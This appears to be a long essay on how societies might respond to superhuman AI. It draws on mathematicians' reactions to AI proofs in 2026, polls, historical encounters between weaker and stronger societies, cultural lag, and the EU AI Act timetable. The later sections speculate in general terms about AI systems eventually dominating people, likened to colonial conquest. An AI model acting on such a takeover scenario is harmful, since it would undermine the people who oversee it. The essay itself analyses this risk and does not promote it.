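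That distinction became harder to maintain on 6 October, when OpenAI released its 722 papers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the journalist Siobhan Roberts that one of the proofs would have earned a human an "instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won that medal in 2022, found 16 problems from his own area in the release and cried so loudly that he woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said (Mint, *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*).

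Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026) describes more than a hundred testimonies on the blog *Proofs and Prompts*. Matt Zaremsky's group had worked on the Boone–Higman conjecture for four years, making about one breakthrough a year. He compared the work to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton, until a trillion-dollar company dynamited the site and handed over the bones. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, grieved for the years she had expected to spend thinking about her problem, and had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week. Many of the writers missed the search itself more than their rank among problem-solvers. The collection cannot show how common such grief was, because people who felt little distress had less reason to post.

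Few mathematicians expected the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by the AI Claude and Levent Alpöge on 20 November. According to the blogger Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters had put a proof at around 2035 just a week earlier, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Alpöge wrote that it was natural to feel "a loss of a principal guiding light", although he saw the proof as the dawn of something greater. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that he was "nothing but in awe and excited". His colleague James Maynard was also excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Tao complained that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment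 for mathematics*.

Much of the anger has been directed at people and companies. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof without fully understanding it, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* In September, 25 Fields medallists had already signed an open letter about AI companies. The letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, warned of "a general threat to intellectual work" and complained that companies rush to announce solutions without properly crediting earlier work. The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos reports that Nestor Guillen of New York University sees the companies, not AI itself, as the threat. He suspects them of promoting the idea that machines will replace people in order to raise their own valuations.

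So far, mathematicians have responded mainly through their institutions. The International Mathematical Union endorsed a declaration on AI in June, and more than 300 people attended a hurriedly arranged meeting at the Royal Society in London in late October, with another 700 online. But these reactions are only weeks or months old, and the effect on jobs is not yet clear. A profession with its own societies, prizes and journals can also organise more easily than people who have little in common except that a machine does their work better.

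Mathematicians are reconsidering what deserves respect, much as Santoro and Monin's participants did. A mathematician of 45 years' experience argues in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* that over the past century his profession gave more prestige to finding proofs than to understanding them, and must now rethink what it values. Alessandro Masullo, who was working on a Riemann proof without AI, called the flaws in his draft "a testament to the fact that a human being has been working". Some of this may be consolation, but as early as 1994, when no machine threatened to take over the proofs, the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand it.

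Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, expects people to keep doing mathematics for pleasure, as they kept playing chess. Duminil-Copin has recovered too, and compares the situation to building a new house after losing the old one. He hopes mathematicians will spend more time explaining their subject to other scientists, teachers and the public. But a university that pays people to find proofs may not pay as many to explain them. Children may also be affected. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *On the day the Riemann hypothesis fell to AI*, a father describes ending the daily arithmetic lessons he gave his five-year-old son. A reader replied that this was like giving up swimming because submarines exist.

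### What polls have found

Many people already believe that AI is more intelligent than they are. In a January 2025 Elon University survey of 500 American adults who used AI models such as ChatGPT, 49 per cent said the models were smarter than them, including 26 per cent who said they were a lot smarter. This belief had not stopped them from using the models. But the survey included only people who had chosen to use AI, so it could not show how non-users felt.

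More Americans expect AI to worsen people's creative thinking and ability to form relationships than to improve them. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 53 per cent expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16 per cent expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50 per cent and 5 per cent.

Questions about superhuman AI produce stronger opposition. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5 per cent wanted development to proceed as fast as possible. The answers combine fear of an accident with dislike of being surpassed, so they do not measure status threat. All three polls were American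 and took place before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

### Whether people would still need one another

In *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, the philosopher Dan Williams says he thinks AI's greatest effects will come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well", and that these tools will make people less dependent on one another. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, an interview published by Mounk, he says he is not persuaded by the arguments that rogue AI will kill everyone.

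People who depend on one another have a reason to treat one another well, as when someone may need a neighbour to mind the children. They also learn to compromise in unions, churches and parents' associations, which they join partly because they need what other members provide. If AI supplied the childcare, the advice and even the company, people could be more comfortable and have less reason to put up with one another. The associations that support democratic politics could then weaken even if nobody felt humiliated or resentful.

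In an early study of chatbots as company, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use one every day for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it more ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of resulting from it.

One reply is that most people have never been the cleverest person around, and they get their self-respect from those near them. A village schoolteacher can be proud of her work without comparing herself to Einstein. *The Local-Ladder Effect* (Anderson et al., 2012) found that respect within people's own groups predicted their well-being better than income and education did. It also followed business students after graduation and found that their well-being rose or fell with the respect they received in their new surroundings. On this evidence,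 a superintelligence in a distant data centre might matter little to most people's self-respect.

The reply works better against the idea of status threat than against Williams. The schoolteacher's neighbours respect her partly because she teaches their children, and they may stop needing her to do that. Friendship could be more durable, because people value a friend's attention partly because it is scarce, and an AI system can give the same attention to millions. But a technology can draw people away from their friends without being better than them. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam attributed perhaps a quarter of the decline in Americans' civic participation to television and other electronic entertainment.

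## Societies that met more powerful ones

Psychologists can measure how a few hundred people react to an article about AI, but nobody can run an experiment on a whole society. So writers who want to know how a society might react have turned to history, especially the history of peoples who met far more powerful societies.

### Two famous warnings

In November 1959 NASA hired the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, to plan research on how space exploration might affect society. Donald Michael led the work. In a passage on extraterrestrial life in *Summary of Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities*, Michael, Baranson and colleagues (1960) warned that societies sure of their place in the universe had "disintegrated when confronted by a superior society". They added that others had survived, though changed. A longer version of the passage, quoted in Gizmodo's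 *The Brookings Institution Gave NASA Advice About Extraterrestrial Life*, refers to many examples in "anthropological files".

Michael and colleagues did not name any of these examples. Their notes on the subject, in *Footnotes for Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities* (1960), cite a press release about radio telescopes, some articles on religion and a book about a radio play in which Martians invade. In one note, they recommend a comparative study of societies that met technologically advanced ones, and comment, "Some thrived, some endured, and some died." They had set out to propose research rather than make predictions, and extraterrestrial life took up about two of their 186 pages, according to the Brookings Institution's *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life*. Others soon made the warning stronger. Within weeks, a UFO group told readers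 of its newsletter, reproduced in Ridge's *Brookings Report, 1960* (2006), that contact could bring "the collapse of our civilization".

The notes also report speculation that scientists and engineers might take the discovery of superior beings hardest, because their work is most closely tied to mastering nature. The grief of some mathematicians in autumn 2026 fits this, although nobody has compared them with other professions.

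Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018) after hearing a talk about an AI program that taught itself to play Go. He wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture "incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them". He says nothing more about the Incas, and most of the essay concerns his fear that AI will reach conclusions it cannot justify in human terms, leaving societies unable to make sense of the world they live in. A reply in e-flux, *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, asks why more capable machines must end the Enlightenment.

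Awe of the Spaniards did not stop the Incas from fighting back. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, ambushed and captured the Inca ruler, Atahualpa, but Atahualpa had only just won a civil war, and many of the Incas' subjects joined the Spaniards. Four years later Manco Inca besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco with a huge army, and some of his men learned to ride captured horses. His successors ruled a small independent state in the mountains until 1572.

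Michael and Kissinger both imply that merely meeting a more powerful society can unsettle a weaker one so badly that it collapses. Four better-documented encounters, in Mexico, southern Africa, East Asia and Siam, can be used to test this idea.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. They had ships, horses, cannon and steel swords. The Mexica, the Aztecs who ruled from Tenochtitlan, had none of these, but they had far more soldiers and knew the country. In June 1520 they drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of them.

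Camilla Townsend argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that the Mexica quickly saw that the Spaniards had better technology and responded intelligently. She rejects the story, still often repeated, that they took the Spaniards for gods. One of the first people to print that story was Cortés's former chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who published his history in 1552 and had never been to the New World. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* also rejects it, along with the idea that a few Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004) criticizes Restall for sometimes attacking straw men, because earlier historians had already dismantled much of what he calls myth. That criticism concerns his originality, and the earlier historians' agreement makes his main corrections look safer.

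Cortés defeated the Mexica because he had native allies. An archaeologist writing for Oxford University Press (2021) says that tens of thousands of Mesoamericans took part as warriors, guides and translators. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Mexica had surrounded and cut off from trade in salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés for about two weeks, then decided that he was more useful as a partner. By the final siege he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and many times that number of allies. Thousands of Tlaxcalans carried the timbers for thirteen warships over the mountains so that he could attack the island city from its lake. The Publishers Weekly review of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the war as in many respects a civil war between natives.

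Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed the new ruler, Cuitláhuac, after about eighty days on the throne. It also killed some of the Spaniards' Tlaxcalan allies, including a leading lord. Despite the epidemic, the city held out for almost three months in 1521. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* makes the traditional case that disease left the Aztecs unable to defend themselves, but the recent books reviewed in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* give less weight to disease and technology than popular histories do. Disease mattered more after the conquest, and by common estimates central Mexico lost around nine tenths of its indigenous population in the following century.

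The Aztec empire was the first institution to break up. Subject cities had kept their own rulers and paid tribute to the Mexica, so a ruler who changed sides only had to send the tribute elsewhere. At the end of 1520, some leaders of Texcoco, one of the three cities that had founded the empire, joined Cortés. Tenochtitlan, the Mexica capital, fell on 13 August 1521, 28 months after Cortés landed.

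The local city-states lasted much longer, and went on choosing councils and keeping records in their own language, Nahuatl, for more than two centuries. Tlaxcala kept its own government under the Spanish Crown. Further south, the Spaniards did not conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

The Xhosa, who live in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, had known Europeans for generations before their worst disaster. Between 1779 and 1853 they fought eight frontier wars, first against Dutch-speaking settlers and later against Britain. They acquired guns and horses, but Britain could replace its losses by sea, and the Xhosa lost much of their land. In 1855 lungsickness, a disease brought by imported cattle, began to kill their herds. A new British governor, Sir George Grey, was also weakening the chiefs, who had lived partly on the fines they imposed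 as judges. He offered them salaries and sent British magistrates to sit beside them.

In April 1856 a girl of about fifteen named Nongqawuse said that strangers near the Gxarha river had told her the dead would rise and bring new herds if people killed their cattle, destroyed their grain and stopped planting. Her uncle Mhlakaza spread the message, and the Xhosa king, Sarhili, supported it. When nothing happened in August, believers blamed those who had kept their cattle. In February 1857 the last day on which many people expected the prophecy to come true also passed without result.

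The historian J. B. Peires estimates in *The Dead Will Arise* (1989) that about 85 per cent of adult Xhosa men took part in the cattle-killing of 1856–57. They killed some 400,000 cattle, about 40,000 people starved, and at least another 40,000 left home to look for food. In British Kaffraria, the part of Xhosa country that Britain already ruled, the Xhosa population fell from about 105,000 to under 40,000 during 1857. Sir George Grey, the governor of the Cape Colony, sent many of the survivors to work for settlers, imprisoned leading chiefs and gave much of the empty land to Europeans.

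People have disagreed about the causes ever since. Grey accused the chiefs of starving their followers to drive them into a war, while many Xhosa have believed that Grey himself arranged for someone to deceive Nongqawuse. Peires rejects both explanations and stresses military defeat, the cattle disease and Christian ideas about resurrection, which he thought Mhlakaza had learned as the servant of an Anglican clergyman. Sheila Boniface Davies argued in 2007 that the evidence for identifying Mhlakaza as this servant is weak. Timothy Stapleton interprets the movement as a revolt by commoners against their chiefs, whose power rested on cattle. Helen Bradford criticises earlier historians for neglecting Nongqawuse and the sexual conflicts in her society.

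None of these explanations depends on the Xhosa being overawed by British superiority. Many had in fact been encouraged when Sir George Cathcart, the governor who had defeated them in 1853, died fighting the Russians in the Crimea the following year. Some Xhosa concluded that the Russians were black people like themselves, or even their own dead, and posted lookouts to watch for Russian ships.

The chiefs' control of land and justice had started to break down long before the prophecy. About 75 years of pressure led the Xhosa to the cattle-killing, which ruined them in ten months by destroying the herds that men needed to marry and that chiefs lent to win followers. But chiefly families and the language survived. Sarhili led another war against the colony in 1877, and more than eight million South Africans now speak Xhosa as their first language.

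### Wallace's account of revitalization movements

The American anthropologist Anthony Wallace thought movements like Nongqawuse's follow a common course. In *Revitalization Movements* (1956), he defined such a movement as a deliberate, organised effort by members of a society to build a more satisfying culture. He divided its course into five periods, and the first three fit the Xhosa fairly well.

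1. **Steady state.** Most people can meet their needs in familiar ways. Xhosa life before the frontier wars roughly fits this description, though it was never free of conflict.
2. **Individual stress.** Familiar methods stop working for more and more people. Xhosa men lost land and cattle in one war after another.
3. **Cultural distortion.** People respond in ways that conflict with one another, and institutions no longer fit together. By 1855 Xhosa chiefs were taking British salaries, and people were blaming witchcraft for the death of their cattle.
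4. **Revitalization.** Someone, usually a prophet, offers a new picture of how the world works.
5. **New steady state.** The new ways become ordinary life.

Wallace divided the fourth period into six tasks. The prophet first reworks the "mazeway", a person's mental map of nature, society and themselves. Nongqawuse's visions recast the loss of cattle from a disaster into a preparation for better times. The second task is to communicate the new picture, and the third is to organise followers. Mhlakaza and Sarhili accomplished both within months. The movement failed at the fourth task, adaptation, in which leaders adjust the doctrine to events and resistance. After the first disappointment, its leaders changed the date but kept demanding the slaughter. The movement never reached the last two tasks, transforming the wider culture and making the new practices routine.

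Wallace thought success depended largely on how realistic the doctrine was and how much force its opponents used. His best example of success was the Seneca of western New York, who had lost most of their land after the American Revolution and were struggling with alcohol. In 1799 Handsome Lake, a Seneca man, had visions in which he learned that his people should give up drink, let men take up farming and keep their families together. The Seneca could do these things, and no army tried to stop them. His followers still recite his teachings.

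The model fits the Xhosa partly because it allows for failure at every point, so few cases could refute it. But it does show that people who have lost their place in the world may try to rebuild their society, rather than become resigned or resentful as is commonly assumed. Their new plan may still fail and leave them no better off.

### Japan and Qing China

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy entered what is now Tokyo Bay with four warships, two of them steamers. Japan was behind in industry and weapons, with no steamships and few modern guns, but it had many literate people, busy markets and experienced officials. In 1854 the government of the shogun, the military ruler, signed a treaty opening two ports to American ships. A second treaty, in 1858, took away Japan's power to set its own tariffs and put Americans in Japan under American law.

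Japan's government had warning before Perry arrived. Dutch traders at Nagasaki had long supplied Western books, and officials knew that Britain had defeated China in 1842. In 1844 the Dutch king wrote to warn Japan that it could not stay closed, and in 1852 the Dutch reported that an American expedition was coming.

The shogunate was the first institution to collapse. The shogun's title made him the general responsible for subduing barbarians, and he had failed to do so. In 1868, less than fifteen years after the first treaty, an alliance of domains, which were territories under hereditary lords, overthrew him in the emperor's name. The new government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873. In 1876 it replaced the hereditary stipends of the samurai, the warrior class to which most of its own leaders belonged, with government bonds. A year later, conscripts defeated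 a samurai rebellion. Japan adopted a constitution in 1889 and elected a parliament in 1890, though only about one person in a hundred could vote.

Japan kept its imperial house, local administration and independence, but it became a very different country from the one Perry had visited. Its leaders preserved the state by dismantling most of the old political order, including their own class privileges.

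Qing China had encountered the same kind of power earlier, when Britain defeated it in the Opium War of 1839–1842, opened five ports and took Hong Kong. The Qing government lost control of its tariffs and of foreigners in the ports long before it lost the power to rule. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–1864 was a much worse crisis at home, and killed at least 20 million people. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, was a failed examination candidate who had become convinced that he was the younger brother of Jesus. To defeat him, the court let provincial officials raise armies and taxes of their own.

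China had access to Western techniques. From the 1860s, officials built arsenals and shipyards, hired foreign engineers and bought modern warships from Germany. But the examinations that led to a government career still tested the Confucian classics, and the ships belonged to separate regional fleets. When China and Japan went to war in 1894, the northern fleet fought the Japanese navy almost alone and lost. The government abolished the old examinations in 1905, and the dynasty fell in 1912, seventy years after its first defeat by Britain.

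Historians disagree about why Japan and China fared so differently. Japan was smaller, and its rulers did not have to recover from a war like the Taiping Rebellion. The Qing emperors were Manchus ruling a Chinese majority, so strengthening Chinese armies was risky for them. Japan was also lucky that Britain and France were busy in the Crimea, India and China during its weakest years, and that the United States then had a civil war.

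### How Siam survived

Siam, now Thailand, was the only country in Southeast Asia to avoid colonial rule, although it was far weaker than the European empires in ships, weapons and money. As in China, the government first lost control over trade and foreigners. An 1855 treaty with Britain capped import duties at 3 per cent and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts.

The kings used the time this concession gave them. Mongkut, who ruled from 1851 to 1868, had learned English and Western astronomy. His son Chulalongkorn replaced semi-independent provincial rulers with salaried officials and hired advisers from several countries so that no single power could dominate his ministries. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claim to the land east of the Mekong, most of present-day Laos. It later ceded western Cambodia to France and four Malay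 states to Britain. The monarchy survived and kept the central plain, and the king had more control over this smaller territory than any of his predecessors had.

Siam's survival depended on its location as well as on good government. Burma's king Mindon also reformed his administration and sent missions to Europe, but Britain annexed what was left of his country in 1885, seven years after he died. Siam lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their armies out of its central valley because neither wanted the other there. The agreement did not cover Siam's outer territories, where most of its later losses occurred. Siam did not regain full control of its tariffs and courts until the 1930s.

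### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time available | Political unity | Access to the stronger side's techniques | Rivals to play off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Months | Low | Very little | A rival Spanish force, which Cortés absorbed |
| Xhosa | Decades | Low | Guns and horses, but no industry | None within reach |
| Japan | About ten years of warning, then fifteen before the shogunate fell | Low at first, high after 1871 | High | Several Western powers |
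| Qing China | Seventy years | Low after 1850 | High | Several, though they often acted together |
| Siam | Decades | Fairly high, and rising | High | Britain and France |

No single factor explains the outcomes. China had much more time than Japan and similar access to Western techniques. Japan was hardly united when Perry arrived, but its civil war in 1868 and 1869 killed fewer than 10,000 people, and afterwards one government could tax and command the whole country. Rivalry between foreign powers helped Siam, but in China, once one power had won a concession, the others often demanded the same privileges. With five cases and four factors, many explanations would fit equally well.

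The table does count against the Brookings warning in one respect. The Mexica believed their sacrifices kept the sun moving, the Qing court treated foreign envoys as bearers of tribute, and many Japanese thought of their country as the land of the gods. All of these societies were sure of their place, so their confidence cannot explain why some collapsed and others adapted.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

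The choice of cases biases the argument, because collapses attract more attention than adaptations. Suppose strangers arrive in 100 societies and 20 of those societies collapse. If historians write about 18 of the collapses but only 12 of the 80 adaptations, collapses will make up 60 per cent of the recorded cases, although the true rate is 20 per cent. Few people who write about superintelligence mention Tonga, which adopted a constitution in 1875 and kept its own monarchy throughout seventy years of British protection. Collapses can also be undercounted, because epidemics wiped out some peoples before anyone had recorded their names. Nobody has made the full count that Michael and colleagues would have needed.

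A more serious problem with the comparison is that none of these gaps was in intelligence. Europeans had better weapons, resistance to certain diseases, and organisations that could send fleets and money across the world. The people they met could understand all of it. Mongkut calculated when and where the total solar eclipse of August 1868 would be visible, and he invited European officials to watch it with him. Japan learned to build and command modern warships in about a generation. If AI systems think in ways that people cannot follow, study may not close the gap, and the weaker side will have lost the method that worked best in the past. On the other hand, AI does not carry diseases such as smallpox, and much of what makes the American cases so terrible has no obvious counterpart.

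The newcomers were also human, and they wanted land, labour, gold and converts. This made them dangerous, but it also gave the weaker side something to bargain with. Spanish settlers needed people to work for them, and the Crown wanted taxpayers. Some Spaniards could also feel ashamed of the settlers' cruelty. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas campaigned against it, and in 1542 the Crown passed laws to restrain the settlers, who resisted and often ignored them. AI systems may not want farmland or servants. If so, they would have less reason to intrude on people's lives, but they would still use land and electricity, and they would not need people as the settlers did.

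The most encouraging difference is that people build AI. The Mexica could not inspect Cortés before he sailed, train him to obey their courts or decide how many ships he should have. AI developers can test a system before releasing it, and governments can in principle stop them. AI systems also learn from human writing, so they are not as foreign as the Spaniards were. But they start out inside companies, ministries and homes, so there is no border at which to keep them out. If AI remains a tool of the people who control it, the historical comparison will become more accurate, because the meeting will be between two groups of humans.

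### Lessons that still apply

Some lessons depend on how the weaker side behaved, so they hold even if AI is nothing like a European empire. Cortés could not have defeated the Mexica if their neighbours had refused to join him. The Tlaxcalans had reason to join him, since the Mexica were a danger they knew well. People who fear a rival country, company or party may likewise gain by relying on a powerful AI system to defeat it, even if everyone ends up weaker. Unity among the weaker side cannot guarantee its safety, but without unity the stronger side can recruit most of the force it needs from among them.

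Britain and France protected the middle of Siam because neither trusted the other with it, and they bargained over the rest. Playing AI systems or their owners off against one another might likewise keep people only partly safe. A balance among AI developers might last only while they remained roughly equal, and it would protect only what each developer most wanted to keep from the others.

A society can also survive the fall of its government, as Japan's did. Japan's new leaders gave up the domains and the samurai class and kept the country independent, but this required them to abolish their own privileges willingly, while they still had the power to refuse. The Qing court defended more of the old system for longer and lost nearly all of it. People who ask whether political structures will outlast human pre-eminence should therefore ask which structures they want to keep.

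The most direct warning comes from a successful institution, the Qing customs service. In 1854, while rebels held the Chinese part of Shanghai, foreign consuls and a local official arranged for foreigners to assess customs duties there. The system was so honest and efficient that the government extended it to other ports, and from 1863 an Irishman, Robert Hart, ran it as a Qing employee. By the end of the century it was assessing a large part of the central government's income, though Chinese officials still held the money. During the revolution of 1911, when the dynasty could no longer protect that arrangement, the foreign inspectors took control of the revenue as well, and they paid China's foreign creditors before releasing anything to its new government.

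## The speed of institutional change

Siam gave up control of its tariffs in 1855, and its kings had almost forty years to rebuild their government before French gunboats reached Bangkok. If the gunboats had come in 1856, very little of that rebuilding would have been done. Societies also need time to adapt to a new technology. Legislators take years to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and find out whether it works, so a society may cope with a change spread over a century but not with the same change in a decade.

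### Cultural lag

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that inventions usually come first and that laws, families and other social arrangements adjust later, a delay he called "cultural lag". He also thought inventions would come faster and faster. *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that new inventions combine existing ones, so the number of possible combinations grows as inventions accumulate.

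Ogburn earned his doctorate in 1911 with a statistical study of child labour laws, according to *Sociology and Scientism*. *Social Change*, an early review of his book of the same name, describes how the move from farming to industry disrupted family life until governments introduced compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and limits on child labour.

His main test case was industrial accidents. An American worker injured by a machine had to sue his employer for compensation, and usually lost if a fellow worker had caused the accident. That rule may have suited small workshops. By about 1870 factories and railways were injuring workers in large numbers, but most states introduced automatic compensation only after 1910, and Mississippi waited until 1948.

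A lag does more damage when conditions change faster. Suppose an industry grows by 3 per cent a year and legislators take ten years to respond to it. By the time they pass a law, the industry has grown by about 34 per cent. If it instead grows as much each year as it used to in ten, it will reach about 19 times its original size over the same ten years. A few amendments might fix the law in the first case, but in the second, legislators would be regulating something they had never seen when they started.

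### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything people discovered, built and fought over between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. In that decade, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

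MacAskill and Moorhouse worry because people would not speed up along with technology. If everything sped up equally, people would make the same decisions in less time. In a second version of the experiment, technology advances as it really did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions would also keep their fixed schedules, with elections still held every four or five years, and children would still take eighteen years to grow up.

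MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a decade because AI research effort is growing so fast. In early 2025 they estimated that the computing power available to run AI systems was growing 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally able systems each year as the year before. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Once AI systems did as much research as people do, one more year of the same growth would make their contribution 25 times as large.

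This figure counts researchers rather than discoveries. Twenty-five times as many physicists waiting for the same particle accelerator would not produce 25 times as many results. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development, and faster in fields such as mathematics.

### Industrial Britain

Economic historians have measured one long period in which wages and laws lagged behind a new technology. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economist Robert Allen found that British real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to keep up with output after mid-century. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels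 Pause* (2019) quotes Allen's figures for 1780 to 1840, which are shown in the table alongside those for the next sixty years.

| | 1780–1840 | 1840–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Up 46% | Up 90% |
| Real wages | Up 12% | Up 123% |
| Reform Acts | 1832 | 1867, 1884 |
| Main Factory Acts | 1802, 1819, 1833 | 1844, 1847, 1878 |

Even the technology changed slowly by modern standards, since growth of 46 per cent over sixty years is about 0.6 per cent a year, but Parliament was slower. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Parliament did not limit the hours of mill apprentices until 1802, or those of all children in cotton mills until 1819. It left enforcement to local magistrates, and many mill owners ignored both laws. Parliament did not provide for inspectors until the Act of 1833, and then for only four. Until 1832 Manchester, the centre of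 the cotton industry, had no member of Parliament of its own, while Old Sarum, a deserted hill, had two.

Britain kept its monarchy, Parliament and courts through the Industrial Revolution and escaped the revolutions that spread across Europe in 1848, but many people suffered. In 1812 Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death. In 1819 cavalry charged a peaceful crowd demanding reform in Manchester, and about 18 people died. Edwin Chadwick reported in 1842 that the average age at death in labourers' families was 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland, with both averages lowered by the many deaths among children. That year the Chartists, who wanted votes for all men, presented a petition with more than three million signatures, and Parliament rejected it. Many people who had started work in 1800 died before wages caught up, and men without property did not gain a general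 right to vote until 1918.

Wages were rising with output before most working men could vote, so political reform does not explain their recovery well. Allen argues that wages recovered because employers invested their high profits in machinery until there was enough of it to raise the demand for workers. Wages could recover this way with AI only if the new machines still needed people to work with them.

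The economic historian Nicholas Crafts doubts that technology took income from labour. He finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages grew about as fast as productivity when he measured them against the prices of what workers produced, but more slowly when he measured them against the prices of what workers bought. If he is right, Britain's experience is not an example of machines taking labour's income, though British workers still waited decades for a clear rise in living standards.

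At ten times the speed, the sixty lean years would have lasted six. A Parliament could sit for seven years at the time, so the whole period might have passed without a general election. The law of 1819 would have followed that of 1802 after less than two years, before anyone had much evidence of the earlier law's faults. In reality, many children of handloom weavers could avoid their parents' dying trade, but six years would have been too short for most of them to grow up. On the other hand, a worker might well prefer six lean years to sixty.

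### The timetable of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first bans applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. But the technical standards were not ready, and in July 2026 an amending law moved the deadline to December 2027. The deadline for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, is now August 2028.

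August 2024 and December 2027 are forty months apart. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In 2026 both the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double ten times in forty months, a 1,024-fold increase. If the best system at the start could manage a one-hour task, the best system at the end could manage one that would take a skilled person about six months of full-time work.

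This calculation is an illustration, and the trend may not hold. If task length doubled every seven months, the rate METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would grow about 52-fold over the same 40 months. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so its current tests cannot show whether the trend has continued. Most of the tasks involve software, so a thousandfold increase in their length would not mean a thousandfold effect on society.

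The Act is also more flexible than its timetable suggests. It applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold without proposing a new law. Legislators can also act quickly against a narrow harm that almost everyone condemns. The amending law of July 2026 banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, and the ban took effect that December, little more than four months later.

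### The case for slow effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to compare the speed of institutional change with the growth of AI's abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, even if its abilities keep improving quickly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. Developers first improve a model, and companies then build products with it. People then learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them, which takes longest.

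Electricity in factories shows why institutions can be slow to change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a July talk, Narayanan describes how owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric power and kept the rest of the factory as it was, which gained them little. The big improvement came when they brought power to wherever a worker needed it and reorganised the building around the assembly line, which took forty years.

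He applies the same reasoning to programmers, who decide what to build, write the code, and then test, deliver and maintain it. Even before AI, writing code took up perhaps a third of their time. If AI did that third instantly, a 30-day project would still take 20 days. Programmers would work 1.5 times as fast, however good AI became at writing code. Narayanan's team also found that over about two years AI agents, which carry out tasks with several steps, became far more accurate but only five to ten percentage points more reliable. If an agent fails on three tasks in ten and people can't predict which ones, it is hard to let it do any of them unsupervised.

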